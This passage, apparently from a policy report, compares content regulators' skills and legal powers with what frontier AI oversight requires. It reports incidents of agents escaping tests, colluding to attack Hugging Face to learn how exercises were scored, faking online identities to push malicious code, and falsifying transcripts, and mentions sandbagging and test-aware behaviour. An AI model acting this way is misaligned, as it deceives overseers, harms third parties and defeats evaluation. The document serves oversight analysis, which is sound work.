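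When Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nearly all of its staff came from the regulatory division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Senate committee's main additions were independence, money and research. It expected the regulators' staff to grow to 1,923 and their operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million. They would also get their own safety research office, so they would no longer have to rely on the part of the AEC that promoted reactors.

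This complicates the choice between an existing regulator and a new one, because a legislature can give the job to a new agency that then hires the existing one's staff. If Australia's frontier regulator recruits investigators from eSafety, or an American one recruits lawyers from the FTC, some expertise will transfer even though the older agency's mandate hasn't changed. But the AEC's staff were reactor specialists who went on regulating reactors, and investigators of online abuse would have much more to learn.

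A separate agency can still come under pressure to be more helpful to industry. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* describes a "near-death experience" for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1990s and a new round of reform under a 2024 law and an executive order from President Trump.

### Expertise before and after the mandate

In most of these histories the agency had some expertise before its mandate grew, but not the kind it would need most afterwards. In 1937 the FDA was good at testing products and tracking down bad ones. Judging whether a drug works takes clinical trials and statistics, and the agency built up much of its knowledge of those after 1962. The 1962 law also required it to review the thousands of drugs it had approved since 1938 based only on evidence of safety, but that review didn't begin until 1966, when the FDA brought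 in the National Academy of Sciences to assess them.

Congress trusted the FDA to run such a review before the agency had learned how. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the four parts of an agency's reputation in Carpenter's theory: whether it gets decisions right, has the technical know-how, follows proper procedure, and behaves morally. The elixir recall and the thalidomide decision, which persuaded legislators to trust the FDA, were mostly evidence that it got decisions right.

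If a content regulator handled a frightening AI incident well, legislators might likewise give it duties over frontier models and the money to hire evaluators. But Kelsey's success was in reviewing drugs, and Congress responded by giving the FDA more power over drugs. Closing down nudify sites would be weaker evidence that an agency could judge a model's hacking ability.

An agency with the power to approve products can learn a great deal from using it. *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA (Carpenter 2007, outline and introduction), stresses the difference between acting before a product reaches the market and acting afterwards. A company that needs permission has to produce whatever evidence the regulator asks for. The FDA used this position to define a proper drug trial, and companies organised their research around its definition. Of the content regulators, only the European Commission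 has anything close to this position on frontier models, and even its AI Office doesn't approve them before release.

Congress has also left the FDA's power to approve drugs in place, even though the reputation that helped create that power has declined. In 2000, 61% of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes, only 36% did. Congress had been much quicker to punish the FTC, whose children's advertising rule was only a proposal and whose authorisation was due for renewal.

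A regulator with long experience can still prepare for the wrong kind of accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited two decades of work on reactor safety, and its staff assumed that a reactor would most likely lose its cooling water through a break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Similar malfunctions had already happened elsewhere, but nobody had put the information together. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, paid more attention to control rooms and small failures, and opened an office to study reports from working plants.

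## Trust-and-safety skills compared with the skills of model evaluation

The FDA learned much of what it needed to judge clinical trials after Congress had given it the job. A content regulator that took on frontier models would also have to learn as it went, and how much it had to learn would depend on what its trust and safety staff already knew. Trust and safety workers spend much of their time on how users could abuse a product. Model evaluators do that too, but first they have to find out what the product can do, which is usually obvious for a social network.

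### The two jobs, task by task

The left column of the table lists work that content regulators do themselves or check that companies do. The judgements in the right column are approximate. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use.

| Trust-and-safety task | Nearest task in frontier evaluation | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting abuse into types | Deciding which dangerous abilities to test | The habit of listing how a product could go wrong |
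| Finding known images by hashing and new ones with classifiers | Testing the filters on a model's prompts and answers | Knowledge of classifiers and their errors, but little about hashing |
| Running or checking a moderation system | Testing safeguards against misuse | A good deal, especially about how abusers adapt |
| Handling reports and supporting victims | Incident triage | Ranking cases, keeping evidence, contacting the people affected |
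| Checking users' ages | None | Very little |
| Auditing a platform's risk assessment | Reviewing a safety case | A good deal, until the evidence becomes technical |
| Measuring how common a harm is | Statistics of repeated trials | Sampling and error rates |
| Using test accounts to see what users see | Judging whether a model behaves differently when tested | The suspicion, but few of the methods |
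| None | Eliciting a model's full ability | Almost nothing |
| None | Cyber and biological expertise | Almost nothing, unless the agency has other duties, as Ofcom does in telecoms security |
| None | Examining a model's internal workings | Almost nothing |

Capability tests require knowledge that content regulators rarely need. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, rates cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In 2023 models could manage apprentice tasks, which require less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they were starting to complete tasks that typically require ten years' experience. The report also compares the laboratory instructions that models write with the work of PhD-level experts. Somebody has to write tasks at each level and mark the answers. A vacancy listed by Effective Altruism describes AISI engineers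 working on chemical and biological risks alongside machine-learning researchers, virologists and biosecurity experts. A moderator with years of experience of terrorist material might recognise a dangerous question about a virus, but probably couldn't tell whether the model's answer was correct.

A model may also do badly on a test because the tester used it badly. In *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for its post-training team, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) sought people who could get the best possible performance out of a model in each area of risk by trying different prompts, training the model further, and building it into a larger system, such as one that gives it tools. Without this work, testers can infer little from a low score about what a determined attacker could achieve. Content regulators have no similar task, because no one needs special techniques to find out what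 a social network can do.

Regulators are more familiar with statistics. Ofcom runs large surveys, and the FTC has been hiring statisticians. But a survey can question thousands of people, while Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in AISI's network test came from only 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a standard calculation gives a range of about 7% to 65% for the model's true success rate. A later version succeeded six times, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The second simulation, which only the later version completed, is better evidence of improvement. A good survey statistician could learn to make these judgements fairly quickly.

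A content regulator would need longer to learn how to deal with a model that behaves differently when tested. Ofcom can use test accounts that look like anyone else's, but a model may detect from the task itself that it is being tested. It might then behave unusually well, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for its model transparency team, AISI lists recent work on detecting sandbagging and on identifying models that game tests of how they tend to behave. AISI was looking for experience in areas such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A content regulator could check platforms without that experience.

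### Where the skills overlap

The red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for ways to get past the safeguards on frontier models, then shares what it finds with developers and governments. Trust and safety teams do similar work when they try to make their own company's chatbot produce something it shouldn't. In *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, AISI counted red-teaming "any kind of system" as an advantage, but it mainly looked for hands-on research with large language models, papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and the ability to write research code. AISI didn't expect every applicant to have all of these, but someone whose experience was in moderation policy would struggle to get an interview.

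One project in the advertisement is closer to moderation. AISI wanted to build a test for systems that look for signs of misuse across many conversations with a model. Platforms face the same problem when no single post breaks the rules but an account's behaviour over a month does. People who have tracked fraudsters or groomers over time know that offenders split up their requests, open new accounts and change their wording after a ban. They could help evaluators design more realistic tests, even if somebody else had to write the code.

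The AI Security Institute (AISI) also studies some of the harms that content regulators police. In 2025 it was recruiting for a Societal Impacts team that studied how AI could help criminals, manipulate people or damage their mental health. Ofcom is researching how the language people use about chatbots affects how much they trust chatbots. It has also sorted deepfakes into those meant to demean, defraud or disinform, and listed a dozen ways to reduce the harm, from filters on a developer's model to lower search rankings for deepfake sites. An official who had done this for deepfakes could probably make a sensible start on a similar list for cyberattacks, with a security specialist to correct it.

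Reading a company's risk assessment critically may be the most useful shared skill. An experienced reader asks who tested the product, how long they had, what they left out, and which result would have stopped the launch. eSafety's staff asked the makers of AI companions some of these questions, and recognised the gaps when companies couldn't give error rates. It is harder to judge the answers a company does give. If a developer reports that its model failed 80% of a set of hacking tasks, the reader must know whether the tasks were fair and whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

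The two fields also overlap in incident triage. A good trust and safety team would work in much the same order as the AI Security Institute (AISI) did after its own accident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Within an hour, AISI had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. Its staff then reviewed all 122 runs, contacted the people and organisations affected, and worked with the software-sharing platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

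In the most serious case, an agent created several fake online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Trust and safety staff have dealt with fake accounts for years and might have recognised the scheme sooner than a machine-learning researcher. They would have been less help in explaining why the agent did it. AISI couldn't say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that everything was part of the exercise.

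The incident also shows that specialists make mistakes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the agents internet access, and its staff admit they didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions made it appear to the agents that some tasks couldn't be completed within the rules. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. A content regulator that set up its own testing team would probably make some of the same mistakes and have less experience of containing them.

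### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger incident earlier the same month shows the limits of trust-and-safety skills. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through hacking exercises. It had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving (Defense One, 2026).

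Cotra works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. She and a colleague, Hjalmar Wijk, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and, unusually, their methods. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the exercises were scored. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete as instructed.

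The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for three people to read in six days, so they used AI agents to search it. The search took roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is about 4% of what Congress told the FTC to spend on the TAKE IT DOWN Act in a year.

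Some of the work would be familiar to anyone who has investigated a platform. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI eventually shared a much fuller set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to transcripts, and estimated from the results that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A good FTC or Ofcom investigator would also have asked how the company chose its records, and could have designed a similar check with a statistician's help.

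Other parts of the investigation needed people who knew how models behave. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, so the investigators had to judge how far they could rely on the rest. They also had to decide how far to trust their own AI assistants, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The assistants missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In another case, an assistant described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. An investigator without experience of such models might have accepted a fluent summary without checking it.

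Even experts had to work within limits agreed with OpenAI. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that it needs good relationships with companies and that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its editing decisions. A content regulator is used to companies that resent its questions, and might have worried less about being invited back.

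A mixed team would probably have done best. A regulator's lawyers could have established when OpenAI's managers learned of the attack, whom they told and whether they kept the evidence, while METR's investigators concentrated on the agents. The regulator would still have had to find investigators with skills like METR's.

### Can a regulator buy the expertise?

The best reply to this comparison is that a regulator can commission evaluators instead of employing them, provided that it is an "intelligent customer", whose own staff know enough to ask for the right work and tell whether they have got it. Regulators routinely commission outside experts, as the FTC does with expert witnesses and the European Commission does with its scientific panel. The Hugging Face investigation gives the argument some support, since three outsiders learned a great deal in six days.

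An intelligent customer still needs a few people who could do some of the work themselves, so that they notice when a test covers the wrong ability or a contractor stopped after a weak attempt to get past the safeguards. Perhaps a dozen people, far fewer than AISI employs, would be enough for a content regulator that left the testing to others. Ofcom might already have some of them, most likely in its technology lab. The FTC would find it harder to assemble such a group, since outsiders can't tell how many technologists it has left.

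Pay is the first obstacle. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its red team advertisement that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the basic salary is £74,605, and a technical allowance of £70,395 makes up the rest. AISI sets this pay outside the government's usual framework for digital and data jobs, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it still pays less than the private sector.

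£145,000 is a lot by public-sector standards, though. *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, an October 2026 job advertisement from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers £96,000 to £115,000. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that the science and technology department was offering up to £174,000 for the director general in charge of its whole AI portfolio. That leaves little room to raise a tester's pay before it matches that of the officials who run the policy. Ofcom may have a little more freedom if ministers extend its fees to AI companies, but it would have to explain to its other specialists why evaluators earned so much more.

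Ordinary recruitment rules are also too slow. AISI wanted to hire people who were used to going from application to first day in about a week. In 2024 it asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for permission to appoint some of them without open competition. Part of the case for this, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), was that the roles needed skills that "could not be found across government". AISI then had to report regularly on how it used the exception.

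This is some of the most direct evidence that the skills don't transfer, because officials who had good reason to look for evaluators elsewhere in government said there weren't any. However, they were arguing for an exemption, which gave them an interest in stressing the shortage, and their search may not have included Ofcom's staff, who aren't civil servants. Still, Ofcom already had its online safety teams when AISI was recruiting, and AISI doesn't seem to have treated them as a likely source of evaluators.

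The supply of evaluators is harder to measure, since nobody appears to have published a reliable count. In *Chief Research Officer*, a job advertisement from June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its 100 or so technical staff the largest government team of its kind in the world. Another advertisement, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, puts the whole organisation at around 250 people. AISI has £66 million a year, according to its *About* page, which is more than the European Commission spent on enforcing the Digital Services Act in 2025. Outside government, many of the specialist groups are small. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and security, had grown to just over 30 staff when it published the job advertisement *Research Scientist*.

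These organisations compete for many of the same people. GovAI, a British research centre that trains people in AI policy and research, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI among the places its alumni went in 2025. The EU's AI Office is recruiting too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, and they warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff. AISI might therefore not have many to lend to Ofcom.

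Events in the summer of 2026 suggested that there are few outside investigators. After its own agents misbehaved, the AI Security Institute said it intended to bring in METR for an independent review. METR was already investigating OpenAI. A government institute and one of the largest AI developers had turned to the same small non-profit within weeks, so a content regulator that suddenly needs investigators may have to wait. Those investigators would also depend on developers for access to models, and might hesitate to help fine a developer.

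The shortage may ease. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that 12,500 people work in Britain's wider AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. Most presumably don't test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but some could learn. AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, so new firms don't have to build their own. AI can also do more of the work. METR says its investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, despite the AI's errors. These changes should make routine tests cheaper before they produce more people who can investigate something nobody has seen before.

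A content regulator would also have to offer evaluators interesting work. Ofcom says it attracts technical experts with hands-on work on real regulatory problems, which is a good reason for some people to accept lower pay. But Ofcom has no unreleased models for evaluators to study, while AISI can offer its red team early access to several frontier models and plenty of computing power to test them.

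## Investigative powers compared with what frontier oversight needs

A regulator needs access to a model before its evaluators can test it. That access depends on the regulator's information-gathering powers, which legally require a company to hand over documents, answer questions, run tests or admit inspectors. Some content regulators have strong powers of this kind. Ofcom, for example, can order a company to run a test and can watch the results live. But most of these powers apply to services that people outside the company use, and a developer's own staff may have a new model for months before anyone else does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

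### What each law lets a regulator demand

| Power | Who must comply | What the regulator can demand | Can it order tests? | Can inspectors enter? | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC special reports, section 6(b) | Almost any company in US commerce, apart from banks and a few others | Written answers about its business and practices | Not expressly | No | A court order, plus a few hundred dollars a day |
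| FTC civil investigative demands | Anyone who may hold relevant evidence | Documents, data, objects, written answers and testimony | No | No | A court order, then punishment for contempt |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Regulated services, and outsiders who hold information it needs | Existing or new information, interviews, an expert's report | Yes | Yes | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, and prosecution in some cases |
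| eSafety reporting notices | Social media, messaging and many other online services | A report on how far the service met safety expectations | No | No | Up to A$825,000 a day |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, and businesses that may know of a suspected breach | Information, explanations, access to databases and algorithms | Not expressly, though access may allow some | Yes | Up to 1% of yearly turnover, plus daily penalties |
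| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Documents, information and access to the model | Yes | No | Up to 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The FTC's powers cover the widest range of companies, though they look weak in the table. The Supreme Court upheld section 6(b) orders in United States v. Morton Salt (1950), saying that an agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. A civil investigative demand, which Congress created for consumer protection cases in 1980, is more like a subpoena and must concern a possible violation.

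Ofcom has the fullest set of investigative powers. Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it can make a company generate information that doesn't exist yet, and with seven days' notice it can watch a test remotely. It can appoint a "skilled person" to write a report, and the company has to help that person and pay for the work. It can summon employees for interview, and a schedule to the Act gives it powers of entry, inspection and audit. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for its reply to an information request. If the company lies or destroys evidence, and that manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager can go to prison for up to two years.

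eSafety's reporting notices are much narrower. Under Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021*, a notice must ask how far a service met the government's expectations over a past period of six to 24 months, and the company gets at least 28 days to answer. In some investigations eSafety can also examine people under oath and demand documents. The Federal Register of Legislation's contents list for the Act has no heading on entering premises or ordering tests. eSafety can write testing duties into an industry standard, as it has for abuse material, but the company still runs the tests.

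The Digital Services Act lets Commission inspectors enter a platform's premises, copy its records and require explanations of its algorithms. The AI Act's articles on models include no equivalent power of entry, but they give the Commission access to the model itself, which the other laws don't. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, after consulting the board of national authorities. The Office can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers, especially if the scientific panel has raised an alert.

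Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access to a model can include its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Officials may inspect and change the system while using it, and the developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder them. No content regulator has a comparable written right.

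A developer that expects a bad test result might prefer to refuse the test and pay the fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum fine is 1% of turnover for refusing an inspection and 6% for breaking the main rules, although daily penalties make refusal less attractive. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% for both refusing access and breaking the rules, so a developer with €20 billion in yearly sales would risk €600 million either way. This seems the better design because refusing access doesn't lower the maximum fine.

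### A model that only its developer uses

Suppose a Californian developer finishes a model in March and gives it to its engineers, including a few in Dublin, who use it to write code. The company hasn't set a release date. In May an employee tells a regulator that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks. The regulator wants to see the company's test results and how it contains the model, to have the model independently tested and, if the results are bad, to halt its use.

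A similar case occurred in July 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), when two OpenAI models found previously unknown software flaws while breaking out of a test environment. One of the models was unreleased.

The FTC could probably get the test results. A section 6(b) order can cover a company's business and practices, which include what it tests and who may use its models, even if a model has no customers. An order to run a new test would probably fail, because section 6(b) provides for reports and written answers. The agency could reply that some reports require new work, since courts in the 1970s backed its orders for companies to compile financial figures by product line, even though many didn't keep them in that form. But recalculating accounts is very different from testing a model by having it attack a simulated network.

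A civil investigative demand might go further. The FTC Act's definition of documents includes electronic files and data stored in any medium, so on a literal reading the agency could demand the weights. It would first need a possible unfair or deceptive practice to investigate. If the developer had publicly promised not to use such a model without strong safeguards, the FTC could investigate whether the promise was false. Otherwise it would have to argue that the internal use was likely to injure consumers, which is much harder before anything has gone wrong. The agency couldn't enter the building under either power, and it would need a court injunction to stop the engineers from using the model.

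Ofcom has better powers but would struggle to use them. The engineers' coding tool isn't a "user-to-user" service under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* unless they can share material through it. Even then, the Act exempts tools that a business provides only for its own staff. Section 100(5)(f) lets Ofcom ask companies that don't provide a regulated service for information, but only if it needs the information for its online safety work. That work includes research, so Ofcom might get an answer about whether the model helps fraudsters. Hacking test results aren't relevant to any of Ofcom's online safety functions, so a demand for them would fail under section 100(1). Ofcom also couldn't ask to watch a test, because section 100(3) doesn't cover such companies. Its powers to require skilled-person reports, hold interviews and enter premises apply only where a regulated service is involved.

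Ofcom can do a little more if the developer also runs a public chatbot that searches the web, because the company is then a regulated search provider. Before putting the new model into that chatbot, the company would have to update its risk assessment, and Ofcom could demand the assessment, appoint an expert and interview the engineers. Ofcom might learn a good deal about the model this way. But the assessment would be about illegal content, and the company would not have to update it for the new model until it planned to change the chatbot.

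eSafety's notice would fail at section 56, which applies to the provider of an online service. If the developer had a public assistant in Australia, eSafety could question it about the assistant but not about a different model that Australians couldn't use. The timing would be wrong too. A report on at least the past six months can't tell eSafety what the company intends to do with the model next week.

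Under the Digital Services Act, the request would fail because the model isn't part of a very large platform or search engine. If the developer belonged to the same group as such a platform, inspectors could enter the platform's offices and ask how its algorithms work, but they would need to connect their questions to a suspected breach of the Act. They could ask about a model the platform was about to build into its service, but would struggle to justify questions about one that only wrote code for engineers.

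### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The AI Office has the powers needed for all of the regulator's requests except physical entry. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it once they realise that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so the AI Office may already know about the model. However, the Act may not apply to the model.

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model combined with the software that makes it usable, such as a coding tool. Article 2 covers a system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", but covers a general-purpose model only once a company places it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a developer could refuse an Article 91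 request about a model it has never placed on the market.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests how the Act could still cover a model before any customer sees it. Engineers usually use a model inside a system with tools and permissions, and giving them that system arguably puts it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading could have the odd result that the Act covers weaker internal systems but not those built on the most capable models.

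The developer's best reply comes from the same recital. The duties on models don't apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only sorted the company's invoices would be exempt, but one that wrote the code for next month's product might not be. A model that broke into another company's network would clearly affect people's rights, but nobody has been attacked yet in the example, so the dispute would probably be about how essential the model's coding was.

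The developer could also rely on the exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. To interpret it, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would qualify, but giving a frontier model to a whole engineering department probably wouldn't. The analogy is limited because AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and because "scientific research" in EU data protection law is broad enough to include privately funded work.

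Another weakness is that the Commission's authority can depend on where a developer's staff work. Because the company has engineers in Dublin, the Commission can argue that the company is using the system in the EU. If everyone worked in San Francisco, the Commission would have to show that the system's output was used in the EU. A developer could avoid much of the argument by not giving its European staff access to the model.

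Pistillo calls the matter an open question, and the Commission hasn't settled it. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". In practice, the developer might answer anyway. Most relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice, and the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions before it uses its formal powers. A company that wants to sell its next model in Europe also has good reason to maintain a good relationship with the office.

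Voluntary access has been uneven, though. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos but only about a week for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In the spring, a Commission spokesperson told IAPP that the August powers would secure access to Mythos if officials needed it. That was a reasonable expectation for a model on the market, but it is unclear whether officials could get access to a model kept inside the company.

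### Stopping the model

If the Act applies and the model does badly in the tests, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell therefore had a point when he told MLex that fines are the height of the AI Office's powers, but the article contradicts his claim that the office can't restrict models from the European market.

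The Commission's July regulation goes further. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must find at first sight that the developer has broken the Act, and it must see a risk of serious damage. A court might not uphold this power. The articles the regulation is based on authorise the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a developer could argue that blocking a model is neither.

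None of this fits the example very well, because keeping a model off the market doesn't stop engineers from using it inside the company. Article 93(1)(b) is more useful because it lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission could ask the developer to cut the model's internet access, limit it to a few staff or pause its use. But the evaluation has to come first, so a developer that disputed the AI Office's right to test the model could keep using it during the dispute.

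### What a short amendment could fix

In this example, regulators' powers are limited in form (what they can require) or in scope (which companies and models they cover). The FTC is limited mostly in form, because it can question the developer but can't order a test. Ofcom is limited in scope, because it can order a test but not from this company about this model. eSafety is limited in both. The Digital Services Act is fairly strong in form but far too narrow in scope. The AI Act is strong in form except on powers of entry, but its scope is uncertain.

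Limits of form are easier to fix. Congress could add two sentences to section 6(b), one allowing special reports to include the results of specified tests and one giving the FTC's experts access to the model. The EU could copy the inspection clause from the Digital Services Act into the AI Act. Both changes would be simple to draft because the text already exists in another law or can be adapted from one.

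Parliament could make a short amendment adding frontier developers to the list of people in section 100 of the Online Safety Act who must answer Ofcom's questions. But Ofcom can use its powers only for its functions, so Parliament would also have to give it a duty to supervise dangerous capabilities, and give developers a matching duty to control them. Together, these changes would amount to a frontier AI law within the Online Safety Act. Ministers probably couldn't make them using their new power to regulate chatbots, since it covers internet services.

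The EU has the shortest route to overseeing models that developers use internally. Its legislature could specify that the Act covers the most advanced models once their developer puts them into service for its own use, and that the testing exemption ends there. As Pistillo points out, California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models. Lagodinsky thinks the EU would need to update its Act if the exemption proved as broad as some lawyers fear. Even with that change, the Act would not cover a model still in training or in its first tests, before the company had put it to any use. That gap matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

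An amendment about access also doesn't help a regulator that doesn't know there is anything to ask about. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. In the example, an employee tipped off the regulator. Without that tip, only the AI Office would have had much chance of hearing about the model, through the notification duty, and it wouldn't have learned what the model could do from a notice that it existed.

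### Secrets, attack code and model weights

Content regulators already handle sensitive evidence. All of these agencies deal with trade secrets, and the FTC had to build a separate system for intimate images. Model weights pose a different kind of risk because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no one could get the copy back. An agency that stored the weights of several frontier models would be a highly attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

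Evaluating a model without taking a copy of its weights is usually better. The EU rules allow this, because evaluators can get access to the computers that host the model and work there. The rules don't specify how the Commission should store weights if it does take them. Outside experts must maintain "appropriate security protocols" and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check their security before appointing them, but they don't need a security clearance.

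Some ordinary procedures also work badly with this sort of evidence. Under the same rules, the Commission treats a digital submission as not received if it contains viruses, malware or other threats. The rule is sensible for an office that gets its documents by email, but if the AI Office asked the Californian developer for an attack its model had written, the most important exhibit would be malware. The company would have to deliver it another way, and officials would need an isolated machine to open it.

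The Commission may also order a developer to switch off logging during an evaluation, so that the developer can't see the test questions and train the model to pass. This protects the test, but it also removes a record that could show whether an evaluator had copied the model or used it for something else. The Commission would therefore need to keep a trustworthy record of its own.

Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings against a developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts normally have the right to see the whole file without redactions, under strict terms. If the file compared the model with a competitor's, they might see that competitor's test results. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do more harm than good. Working attack code looks like a strong case for that exception, although the rule refers to harm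 to whoever supplied the document, not to the public.

Clearance matters most when officials need secret intelligence to judge a model's hacking ability. Section 116 of the Online Safety Act covers cases where Ofcom holds material from the UK's intelligence services, and forbids it to pass this on without their consent. Sharing abroad is more limited, because section 114 lets Ofcom send information to a foreign regulator only if ministers have listed that regulator and its work corresponds to Ofcom's online safety work. Ofcom could use this power to exchange evidence about age checks with a body like eSafety, but not to send a warning to a foreign laboratory that tests models for cyber risks.

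The EU's independence rules may also shrink the supply of evaluators. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against regulatory capture, but the people who know most about testing frontier models often learned by working with the companies that make them. The rules don't automatically exclude these people, so the Commission will have to decide how much recent work for a developer should disqualify an expert.

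## Industry-drafted codes as cooperation or capture

A regulator that obtains a developer's test results still needs a rule to judge them by. Under co-regulation, industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. For example, trade associations wrote Australia's codes on AI companions, and eSafety enforces them. For frontier oversight, the drafting process might be more useful than the codes themselves, because it puts a regulator in regular contact with technology companies. Through that contact, the regulator might also come to see its job as the companies do.

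### Fourteen months of drafting

The codes cover material that adults may legally see but children may not, mainly pornography, extreme violence, and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. By law, eSafety must ask industry for a code before it can write its own binding standard. It asked on 1 July 2024 and set a deadline of 19 December, according to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.

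Five trade associations drafted the codes. They represent mobile phone companies, telecoms providers, electronics suppliers, games companies and digital platforms. The examples of members in eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or any company that specialises in AI companions. Social media companies are legally bound to follow *Schedule 4* (2025), the code for social media's core features, but anyone who wants to reproduce it generally needs the associations' permission because they hold the copyright.

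The associations asked for more time, partly because Parliament had just passed a law to keep under-16s off social media. eSafety moved the deadline to 28 February 2025. It gave app stores another month to consider recent rules abroad, according to its *Industry submits draft Codes to protect children from high-impact content* (2025).

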